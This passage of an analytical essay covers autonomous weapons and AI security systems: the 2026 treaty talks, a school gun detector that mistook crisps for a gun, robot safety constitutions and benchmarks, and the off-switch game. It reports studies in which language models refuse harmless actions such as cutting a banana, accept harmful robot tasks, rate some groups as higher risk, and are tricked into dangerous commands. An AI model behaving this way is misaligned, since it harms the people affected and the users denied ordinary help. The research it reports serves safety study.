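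The ban on targeting people would remove most of Sparrow's problem, because no machine would have to decide whether a man on foot had surrendered. The ban would presumably cover a sentry gun that fired at people by itself, but not the remotely controlled robots in Ukraine. It might do little for the crews of misidentified aircraft, since a Patriot missile targets the aircraft rather than the people in it. The restrictions on other weapons would matter more for those crews.

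A ban would also be hard to check. Inspectors could confirm that a sentry gun such as the Super aEgis II was set to require human approval, but not that its owner would keep that setting in a war.

In the United States, the Defense Department's directive 3000.09 doesn't ban weapons that select people, though it doesn't give them the exemption from senior review that some defensive systems have. A directive is also much easier to change than a treaty.

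One argument against a treaty is that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Wood adds that banning the whole class would prevent their use even where they would kill fewer civilians than the alternative. Armies would also give up speed, resistance to jamming and, if Velez-Green is right about the Korean border, some deterrence.

Supporters of a ban can answer that existing law is applied to individual attacks, often after someone has died, and that commanders may not know enough about a machine to predict its mistakes. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could more easily obtain weapons that target people. States have also outlawed whole types of weapon before, including anti-personnel mines, the simplest machines that attack people without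 a human decision, although a mine, unlike a robot, could never be improved enough to detect a raised hand.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after overnight talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict these weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's objections over procedure had already caused several meetings to be cancelled that week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

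The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

The month before, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. That majority could not force a decision in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and a single country can block them. The same rule will apply when the experts finish their work in 2028.

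## A school gun alarm, and robots meant to stop shooters

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only raises an alarm, because the software itself uses no force. But its mistakes can lead police to point guns at a harmless person. On the evening of 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched four teenagers outside Kenwood High School. A gun detector had flagged something in the hand of one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating Doritos.

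The detector, Gun Detect, searches footage from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Staff at its maker, the Virginia company Omnilert, review what the software flags and forward some of it to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety officials then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it and take no further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

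### From a possible gun to a person with a weapon

The district provided most of the times below. The confidence score and the dispatch time come from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and staff | Sent an image of a possible gun, which the software scored at 90 per cent |
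| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Saw no threat and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school |
| 7:17 to 7:21 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours, and forwarded the image |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch | Sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

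The alert had therefore been dead for about 17 minutes when the first officer arrived, and a police sergeant had helped to cancel it.

According to an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, the principal missed the cancellation after she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. The principal said she had also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

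She may only have been asking somebody to check the object, not reporting a gunman. She wrote to the school's officer that it "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The lawsuit also quotes a laughing text that she sent him afterwards, thanking him "for checking". Within six minutes her doubtful message had become a report of a person with a weapon, although nobody had learned anything new about the object. According to the lawsuit, as reported in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the responding officers also had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns.

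Allen could not correct the mistake earlier because neither the software nor its reviewers contact the person in the picture. The first order he heard came from armed police. He put his hands up and asked what was going on. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that one officer allegedly thanked the students for staying put, because running "would have been a real problem". An innocent boy might well have run from a line of police cars.

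The procedure gave an alarm much more force than a cancellation. If the safety officials had validated the alert, they would have phoned the police. They cancelled it, so the system only sent a text, which each recipient had to notice. Anyone who missed the text still had a picture of a possible gun and could restart the police response with a phone call. At Kenwood, the responsible officials had already made the right decision, unlike on the two warships, where officers heard a correction and didn't turn it into an order.

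The number of recipients made this more likely. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each has a 2 per cent chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is then about 26 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for three recipients. A longer list makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, but the principal didn't need to be on it for that, since she was not supposed to act on alerts.

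### "A canceled alert must stay canceled"

Omnilert and school officials both said the system had worked as intended. A year later, the company told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This policy is reasonable for a system that only sends pictures to a person to check, because, as with the sentry gun, a mild response needs much less evidence than a violent one. The problem at Kenwood was that police made an armed stop based on evidence that justified only a second look.

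The company's defence is weaker when applied to its own reviewers. They forwarded an image in which, according to the lawsuit, the district's officials recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes. Perhaps Omnilert tells its reviewers to forward every doubtful case. If so, their approval adds little to the software's score, and a principal who believes trained people have checked the image may trust the alert too much.

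The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, rather than simply mistaking a blue crisp packet for a gun. Allen was holding the packet near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the packet's reflective surface contributed. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the packet looked like a gun.

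The school district and the police reviewed their own responses within about a week. They attributed the problem mainly to staff not following the protocol, and promised reminders and annual training. The inspector general's report, published in November 2025, found more problems, including that officials had no attendance records to prove their claim that they had trained principals before switching the system on. UA.News reports that Kenwood's principal had received no Omnilert training. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, a review of how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators and police partners that month.

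The report also found no racial bias in the software, which analyzes moving objects, not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. Software that doesn't analyze race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if it works badly in poor light and dark skin makes an object harder to pick out. Investigators would need to compare false alarms by race to rule this out. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which investigators can't answer by examining the software.

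The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They want damages and an order stopping the county from using the detector until it has adequate procedures. No court has ruled on their claims yet. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, their lawyers propose that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Officers would be told when a call had started with an AI alert, and nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

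The first two of these would probably have prevented the Kenwood stop, as long as the dispatcher knew that the call came from Omnilert. The last is riskier, because reviewers looking at a blurred image will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun, and Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". A teacher who then sees the gun should not have to persuade the reviewers before calling the police. It would be safer to let anyone reopen an alert based on new evidence, such as seeing a weapon directly. The principal could not have reopened the Kenwood alert under that rule, having only the image that three officials had already rejected.

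The alarms continued after retraining. Later in 2025, Omnilert reported a possible gun at another school in the county, Parkville High, and police searched the school and found no threat. In a message reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Parkville's principal told families that a police supervisor had asked for the search "out of an abundance of caution". Officials moved the students to a safe area while officers searched, a much gentler response to doubtful evidence than pointing guns at the person in the picture.

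### How often gun detectors are wrong

Nobody seems to have published an independently tested error rate for these systems. The closest available evidence is two figures from the inspector general, which Matthews reports. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it forwarded to Baltimore County's schools over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same flags, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required such a call.

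The lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts showed replica weapons or other objects worth inspecting. Flagging a realistic toy gun is an understandable mistake, and a reviewer may want to know about the toy. Still, the great majority of alerts did not involve a danger that needed police, which is to be expected where real guns are so rare.

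The software may look quite accurate if judged by a single camera. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county gets 12 false positives a day. That averages less than one per camera in a year and a half across more than 7,000 cameras, but about one per school every two weeks across 165 schools. A principal therefore regularly receives alerts that turn out to be nothing, but each one still shows her a picture of a possible gun in her own school.

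These figures don't include guns the software misses, since a missed gun produces no alert. The software missed the gun in at least one fatal shooting. In January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school had Omnilert, which raised no alarm before the shooting. A wounded student sued the company in May 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports his claim that Omnilert afterwards removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts.

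Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun had not been visible to the cameras. A spokesman for the school district said the gunman had not been close enough for an accurate reading. A more sensitive setting might have detected the gun if it was visible but too far away, though it would also have produced more false alarms like the one at Kenwood. If the gun was not visible to any camera, that setting would have added false alarms without helping to detect it.

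Omnilert's competitors have similar problems. ZeroEyes, another detector, mistook a pupil's clarinet for a weapon and the school went into lockdown, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. The same article quotes David Riedman, who keeps a database of American school shootings and has "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification". He would rather spend the money on help for troubled children. Baltimore County's three-year contract costs $2.6 million. Riedman's objection is strongest for alerts sent after shooting has started, when everyone can hear it. Omnilert promises a warning before the first shot, which could give people time to lock doors, but Baltimore County's published figures don't show how often it has given one.

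### A robot that gets in the gunman's way

If people usually know about a shooting quickly, a robot might save more lives by slowing the gunman until the police arrive. McClurg (2025) tested this idea in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. The school would already use the robot for another job, such as cleaning, and a school alarm or the emergency services would activate it during a shooting.

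The study had 150 participants in five groups of 30, all men, because nearly all school shooters are male. They wore headsets and walked through a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 shooting, and were told to shoot as many people as possible in five minutes. In most groups, two unarmed robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. An "aggressive" robot predicted where the gunman would be five seconds later and raced there to get in front of him. A "passive" one followed five metres behind. Some robots used flashing lights and a siren, and some released puffs of smoke.

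| Robot | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The best robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the reduction seems to have come from smoke. Adding smoke to an aggressive robot with lights and a siren cut the number of victims by more than a third, whereas adding lights and a siren to a bare robot made no statistically significant difference. When both robots used smoke, the aggressive approach was not clearly better than the passive one. A school might therefore get much of the benefit from smoke devices fixed to the ceiling, though McClurg did not test smoke without a robot.

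The comparison with no robot also has a weakness because, according to one passage in the paper, the no-robot group came from an earlier study. Its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The effect of smoke also appears in comparisons between the robots, so it doesn't depend on that group.

The students who played the shooter in headsets may not act as real shooters would, though McClurg cites earlier work in which role-players matched real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. The simulated robots also worked better than real ones would, because they had no faulty sensors or delays. The study leaves for later work the case of a gunman who learns to ignore the robot or destroys it. The virtual pupils followed a script, so the experiment couldn't show whether smoke would stop real pupils from finding the exit.

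Every trial contained exactly one gunman, and the software gave the robots his position. The study therefore measures only the benefit of correct alarms, although McClurg lists false positives and deliberate misuse among the ethical concerns. A robot that mistook a fleeing pupil for the gunman would block the pupil's escape and surround him with smoke while the shooting continued. Arriving police might also take the pupil for the gunman, and the smoke would make it hard to see whether he had raised his hands.

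At Kenwood, the robot could have reached the boys before anyone cancelled the alert. McClurg modelled the simulated robot on a real machine that travels at up to 1.7 metres a second, so it could cover about 200 metres in the two minutes that the officials needed. Making it wait for their decision would have spared Allen, but it would save fewer people when the gunman is real. If the best robot saved its roughly 16 people at a steady rate over the five simulated minutes, a two-minute delay would cut that number by two-fifths, or six or seven people.

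A designer might try to avoid this choice by sending the robot at once with only its lights and siren, and allowing smoke after a person has confirmed the target. A mistake would then frighten a harmless pupil without blinding him. But the lights and siren had no clear effect on the number of victims.

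## Robots that follow rules written in plain language

The gun detector at Kenwood High School reacted to the position and movement of a boy's hand. It did not take into account that he was eating crisps with his friends, which would have suggested to most passers-by that he was harmless. A robot run by a language model could in principle use such clues, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave. Its owner could also tell it in ordinary sentences to keep attackers out and to allow for visitors who can't hear.

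### From a sentence to a movement

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, splits the work between two models, as Parada explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). A reasoning model takes in video and an instruction, breaks the task into steps, and sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and words into motor commands. When someone asks a humanoid robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelf and puts it in the bin. Meanwhile, the reasoning model uses the video to check whether each step has worked.

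The reasoning model can also use any function that a developer connects to it. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe connecting it to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which then fetched a snack on request. On a guard robot, the functions might control a loudspeaker, a floodlight or a weapon.

Designers can add safety rules in two ways. The simpler is to put them in front of the instruction as text, for example "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". Researchers call a list of such rules a constitution, and the owner can change the robot's behaviour by editing it. Designers can also add a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists several of these programs. One, Safety Chip, blocks actions that break its rules and prompts the model to try again.

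### The banana and the egg

A robot that understands what a rule is for should be less likely to follow it literally. The experiments with "no vehicles in the park" found that language models can consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording, much as people do, but they don't always do so.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, gave a Gemini model a constitution and let people question it over a video call. In one session, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana that lay on a table next to a knife. When a hand lay on the chopping board instead, the model put the chance of a violation at 92 per cent and suggested removing the hand. In another session, it refused to let anyone cut a banana because it had a rule to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing.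 Sermanet and colleagues don't count the objection to cutting the egg as a mistake, since people disagree about eating animals, but they accept that refusing to allow the banana to be cut showed a lack of common sense.

The model had almost certainly learned that people slice bananas, so the wording of the question may explain the refusal. Sermanet and colleagues asked whether an instruction violated the constitution, which they worded this way so that the model would judge strictly by the rules. If they had asked whether cutting the banana was a bad idea, the model would probably have said no. A designer can therefore bring back literal rule-following by asking a capable model a narrow question, such as whether a visitor has failed to give the password.

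### How the ASIMOV test was built

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test called ASIMOV to find out which written rules work best. The name recalls Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story *Runaround* introduced the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

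Dangerous scenes are hard to stage with real people, so the researchers generated many of them. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, asked a model to suggest an unsafe addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and used an image generator to add it. The model then wrote several contexts for each scene, with good and bad instructions for each context. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is sensible for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries and from the plots of science fiction stories. People voted on whether the instructions were undesirable, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs.

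For each bad instruction, the model also wrote a rule against it, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another program then kept only the rules that added something new and didn't conflict with the others.

The researchers also automated the process of adding exceptions, which the engineer Macintyre wanted to do in *Watchbird*. A model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more. Under Asimov's First Law, for instance, a robot surgeon might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure him. An amendment that tells the robot to minimise harm lets it operate. The watchbirds drove a surgeon away for much the same reason, and this process could have found that fault before anyone built them. But it can find only the situations the model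 generates, and after ten rounds the rules tend to become long and vague.

### Did the rules help?

The researchers tested 339 constitutions, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each one normally and then in an "adversary" mode, telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The adversary score shows roughly how much of the guidance comes from the text rather than the model's own values.

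| Rules | Length in characters | Normal score | Adversary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores for the 128 generated rules. In normal use, those rules scored only 4.1 percentage points higher than no rules. Even that may overstate their benefit, because the model without rules was given a vaguer question, about whether an instruction was desirable, and the best of 339 constitutions will have scored highest partly by luck. The rule "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3 per cent in normal use, so most of the good behaviour evidently came from the model itself.

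Although Asimov wrote his laws for fiction, they raised scores by 1.5 points overall compared with having no rules. The effect varied by model. On the questions about injuries, the laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 89.7 to 87.6. Amending the laws lowered their score on the full test.

For a guard robot, the difficult part of the First Law is the ban on allowing harm through inaction. Colledanchise imagines police sending a drone into an abandoned building, where it sees a woman fire a rifle at a man and stops her with a Taser. The two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns, so the drone should do nothing. If the rifle were real, the First Law would push the drone towards intervening, although using the Taser would hurt someone. The drone can't work out which case it is in from Asimov's wording, or from a better understanding of why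 people value life. It needs to notice that nobody is bleeding, or to know that people play such games there.

### Reading about danger and seeing it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap between rules and perception with a successor to the test. Its questions were based on real injury reports and on safety standards for industrial robots. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 92.3 per cent accuracy at identifying the most likely injury in a written scene. When the models had to recognise risks in short videos, accuracy fell by 40 per cent for GPT-5, by 27 per cent for Claude, and by less for Gemini.

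The models also had to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. Smaller, faster models, which suit robots that can't rely on a network connection, generally did worse on the test as a whole.

Jindal and colleagues gave models a picture and a rule about a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to the objects they could safely handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The rule was clear, but applying it meant judging weight from a photograph. A guard robot with the rule "never use force on a child" would have to judge age in the same way, perhaps at night and from behind. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the violations, as did training them on examples of such reasoning, but a guard robot may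 have only seconds to think.

Such tests are still hard for newer models. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) contains 1,632 tasks that test whether a model understands the hazards around it and chooses a safe response. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the reference models, with fully correct decisions on 56.1 per cent of single scenes and 61.5 per cent of longer sequences. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the tasks and the marking differ, but they show that even a strong model of late 2026 makes many unsafe or incomplete decisions on a test designed to be difficult.

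Google's latest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that the new model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restarts it only when the area is clear. This is the right behaviour for a robot that tidies shelves, because it might hurt a person who approaches. The owner of a guard robot may want the opposite, since the robot is there to deal with people who approach. A good score for shelf-tidying is therefore little evidence that the model is suited to guarding. On certification, *ARC* (2026) similarly argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

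Designers can add a second model to check the first. Sermanet and colleagues tried this with seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven with some constitutions, and also without a constitution when given the right prompts. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but a hazard must get through every layer to cause an accident.

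A second model that checks the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Given the same blurred picture of a phone, both may classify it as a gun. The checker's agreement then adds little evidence, just as a third unanswered challenge adds little when the man being challenged is deaf. A checker is better at catching a bad order than a bad image, and most of the people in the earlier cases were harmed because of a bad image or a missing reply.

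### Whom the model expects to be dangerous

A language model may also be biased for or against a person before he does anything. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with robot jobs including rescuing people, cleaning rooms and patrolling for security. For the patrol, the model had to complete a sentence in which a security officer judges someone's risk to be low, medium or high. The researchers changed only the description of the person, such as "a deaf person" or "a British person", and measured the probability the model gave to each answer.

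They ran this test on two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer. GPT-3.5 gave almost everyone a near-zero probability of being high risk, but gave an Iraqi person about 50 per cent. Mistral averaged about 40 per cent, but gave at least 70 per cent to Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people, and at least 50 per cent to Black, Jewish and deaf people, among others. Japanese, British and European people scored lowest.

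The figure for deaf people is especially troubling for a robot that challenges people. Knowing that a man is deaf should make his silence less suspicious, but Mistral's rating would make the robot treat him as more suspicious before it had spoken.

The models were biased in other jobs too. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to a "mute" person as a partner in factory work. It expected a "gypsy" person's room to be dirty but not a "Romani" person's, although both words refer to the same group. In rescue, the bias was often reversed, and both models tended to give low priority to white and able-bodied people. Two robots with the same written rules could therefore distrust different people if they ran on different models.

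The patrol test was artificial. It gave the model one fact about a person, nothing about the person's behaviour, and no way to answer that the fact was irrelevant. The researchers call the task inherently flawed because identity doesn't cause risk. A designer could keep identity labels out of the prompt, but if the model works from camera images, the images would still show a person's skin colour, headscarf or wheelchair.

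In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues asked the December 2023 versions of four chatbots whether a robot could and should carry out various tasks, some of them harmful. HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only one that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. Three of the four also rated it feasible for a robot to send criminals to a separate queue at the entrance to a secure building, though nobody can recognise a criminal by sight. The robot at the gate has a similar job, and a model that rates such a job feasible may not warn its owner that its judgements are guesses.

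The researchers ran each prompt only once and called a model unsafe after a single failure. They compare this strict standard to grounding an aircraft after a critical part fails in an early test. It suits a robot that can hurt people, but it doesn't show how often the robot would fail in use.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The later robot tests, ASIMOV-2.0 (by Jindal and colleagues) and EmbodiSafety, don't show whether newer models do better, because they measure whether a model recognises hazards, not whether it treats a deaf or Muslim visitor as one. Anyone who puts a current model into a guard robot would need to repeat the patrol test, preferably with video of people behaving identically.

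### When the robot looks like the attacker

The person at the gate also has to judge the robot, and he may decide it is a threat. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes someone walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly at what its software treats as a safe distance, and the walker fears he is being stalked. When the pavement widens, the robot speeds up to overtake him, and he might reasonably take this for an attack and hit it.

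American law varies from state to state, but generally allows self-defence when someone reasonably believes that physical harm is imminent and responds in proportion. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable, and courts may consider the person's past experience, such as a history of abuse. The requirement of proportion is easier to meet against a robot than against a human, because a robot is property with no right to defend itself. Zhu and colleagues conclude that destroying a robot could be justified even if it posed only a minor threat. This fits Asimov's order of priorities, which lets robots protect themselves only when nobody comes to harm. But the argument comes from engineers applying general principles to invented cases, so a court might decide differently.

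People also lack shared signals for calming an encounter with a robot. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked another and then stepped back. The court treated the step back as a sign that he had withdrawn from the fight, which restored his right to defend himself. No robot movement has such a widely understood meaning. Copying human manners may not help either, since Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but a human more when he approached slowly.

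A robot that cannot tell whether someone is a threat has a good reason to move closer, where its camera can see more. Suppose it rolls towards the man at the gate to check whether he is holding a weapon. He finally notices a large machine coming at him out of the dark, and he raises his umbrella or runs. The robot has now detected a man who ignored three orders and then raised a long object or fled. Its approach caused that last reaction, which is the kind of behaviour it was checking for. Something similar happened in Iraq when Patriot batteries locked their radars on to friendly aircraft, whose pilots then manoeuvred as an enemy might.

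Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 of the people a robot checks is hostile, and that 60 per cent of hostile people raise an object or run when it appears. If only 5 per cent of harmless people do so while the robot stays where it is, this reaction multiplies the odds of hostility by 12 and raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the robot approaches and frightens 30 per cent of harmless people into the same reaction, the reaction multiplies the odds by only 2, and the correct probability is about 2 per cent. A robot that still multiplies the odds by 12 will overestimate the danger more than fivefold. It will also make this mistake far more often, because six times as many harmless people will react this way.

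A language model could help here if given the history of the encounter. It can presumably infer that a man who raises an umbrella at an approaching robot may be frightened. A classifier that processes one frame at a time can't, because the frame shows the umbrella but not what the robot did just before. The designer still has to include the robot's own movements in the model's input, and a rule about attackers contains nothing to prompt him to do so.

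Zhu and colleagues recommend that robot companies publicly promise to value a person's safety above the robot's whenever the two conflict. This promise is harder for the owner of a guard robot than for the maker of a delivery robot, because an attacker could take advantage of it by smashing the guard robot on his way in.

### From rules to judgement

AI companies are also moving away from detailed rules for their models. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the model should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI argues that more capable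 models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and it is exploring ways to train them on why the principles matter.

The change is limited. Much of what OpenAI retired was detailed guidance on style, and the models must still stay within firm boundaries and accept human oversight. It is also one company's policy for its models in general, but the reasoning applies directly to a guard robot, whose instructions don't cover everything a visitor might do. Fuller would have approved of teaching the robot the purpose of a password rule so that it can handle cases its owner didn't foresee.

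Faithfulness to human intent raises a problem at a gate, however, because the intent is the owner's. The robot may hurt the man in headphones, who has given it no instructions. His protection depends on harm minimisation and the firm boundaries, so it matters how the robot weighs the owner's fear of intruders against a stranger's safety.

Schauer's defence of rules suggests the main objection, which is that judgement is harder to predict and test. An engineer can check whether a robot has left a fenced area, but would have to argue each case to decide whether it acted as a good person would. The ASIMOV results give this objection some support. When the researchers reversed the model's sense of good and bad, scores fell by 27.5 points under the short "Good Person" rules but by only 6.8 under the 128 detailed rules. Vague rules rely on the model's values, so they offer little protection if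 an attacker or a training fault corrupts them.

Long lists of rules are hard to review. The 128 rules and their amendments run to nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and a security manager is unlikely to read them all, let alone notice that two of them conflict. A list of 32 rules, amended twice, was 24 times shorter, and its average score was within about two points of the longer list's. A designer can therefore keep much of the benefit in a document that people can review.

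Testing is difficult whether a robot follows written rules or values, because a language model has to interpret both. If a robot makes no mistakes in *n* independent and representative trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A perfect score on 1,140 questions, the number of human labels in the original ASIMOV test, would rule out only error rates above roughly 1 in 380. A robot that meets 400 people a day could still misjudge someone daily. Rules in plain language are easier to read than computer code, but they give less certainty about what the robot will do, as the banana example showed.

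The objection therefore best supports enforcing some rules outside the model. If a weapon has a physical lock that only a person can open, the lock works the same way whatever the model concludes about the man at the gate. The model could still judge that he probably hasn't heard, and try a light instead of another shout. Its mistakes would then cause delays or sometimes let an intruder through, but it could not shoot anyone by itself. An owner who fears missing an attacker more than anything else may reject this arrangement and want the model to be able to unlock the weapon.

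## Designs that wait, ask or withdraw

A lock on the weapon prevents a robot from shooting by itself, but the robot still has to do something while the man at the gate keeps walking. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that it can wait. A soldier unsure about an approaching figure may shoot because hesitating could get him killed. A robot has no life to defend, so Arkin writes in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that it doesn't need to "shoot first" and that a commander can sacrifice it. Arkin (2015) adds that robots could take far more risks than soldiers to find out whether someone is hostile, and suggests "First do no harm" as their starting point.

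Oleg Fedorishin of the robot maker DevDroid reasoned the same way about fake surrenders. In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026), he says the attacker will just "destroy some metal, and that's all". The robot costs between $26,000 and $29,000, according to Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, a Vietnamese report based on a Forbes article.

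### Metal, and the people behind it

The threshold formula used for the Korean sentry gun shows when this argument works. Suppose an owner values every life at $10 million, an invented figure. If holding fire could lose him only a $29,000 robot, he should use lethal force only when the chance of an attack is above 99.7 per cent. If holding fire would let an attacker kill five people asleep behind the robot, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent, although the robot is equally fearless in both cases.

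Arkin's argument therefore applies when a robot is defending itself, but not when it is defending people. It suits a robot that collects prisoners or scouts ahead of troops. Yet one of the missions he recommended in 2015 was protecting a perimeter in the Korean DMZ, where the gun's whole purpose is to protect what lies behind it. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) writes that commanders can sacrifice robots to protect both noncombatants and friendly forces. That doesn't settle what the robot should do when someone who may be a noncombatant walks towards friendly forces.

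Sometimes losing the robot also means losing the position. According to its commander, the Ukrainian robot that held part of the front line for 45 days was the only thing there, so an attacker who destroyed it could have got through.

Waiting also helps only if it produces better evidence. Arkin lists reliable software for telling combatants from noncombatants as an unsolved problem, and he has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons while research continues. Until such software exists, the obvious way for a robot to get better evidence is to ask a person.

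### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot does better by letting a person overrule it. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off, or switch itself off. Its designers have built it to do what is best for her, but it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad by her standards.

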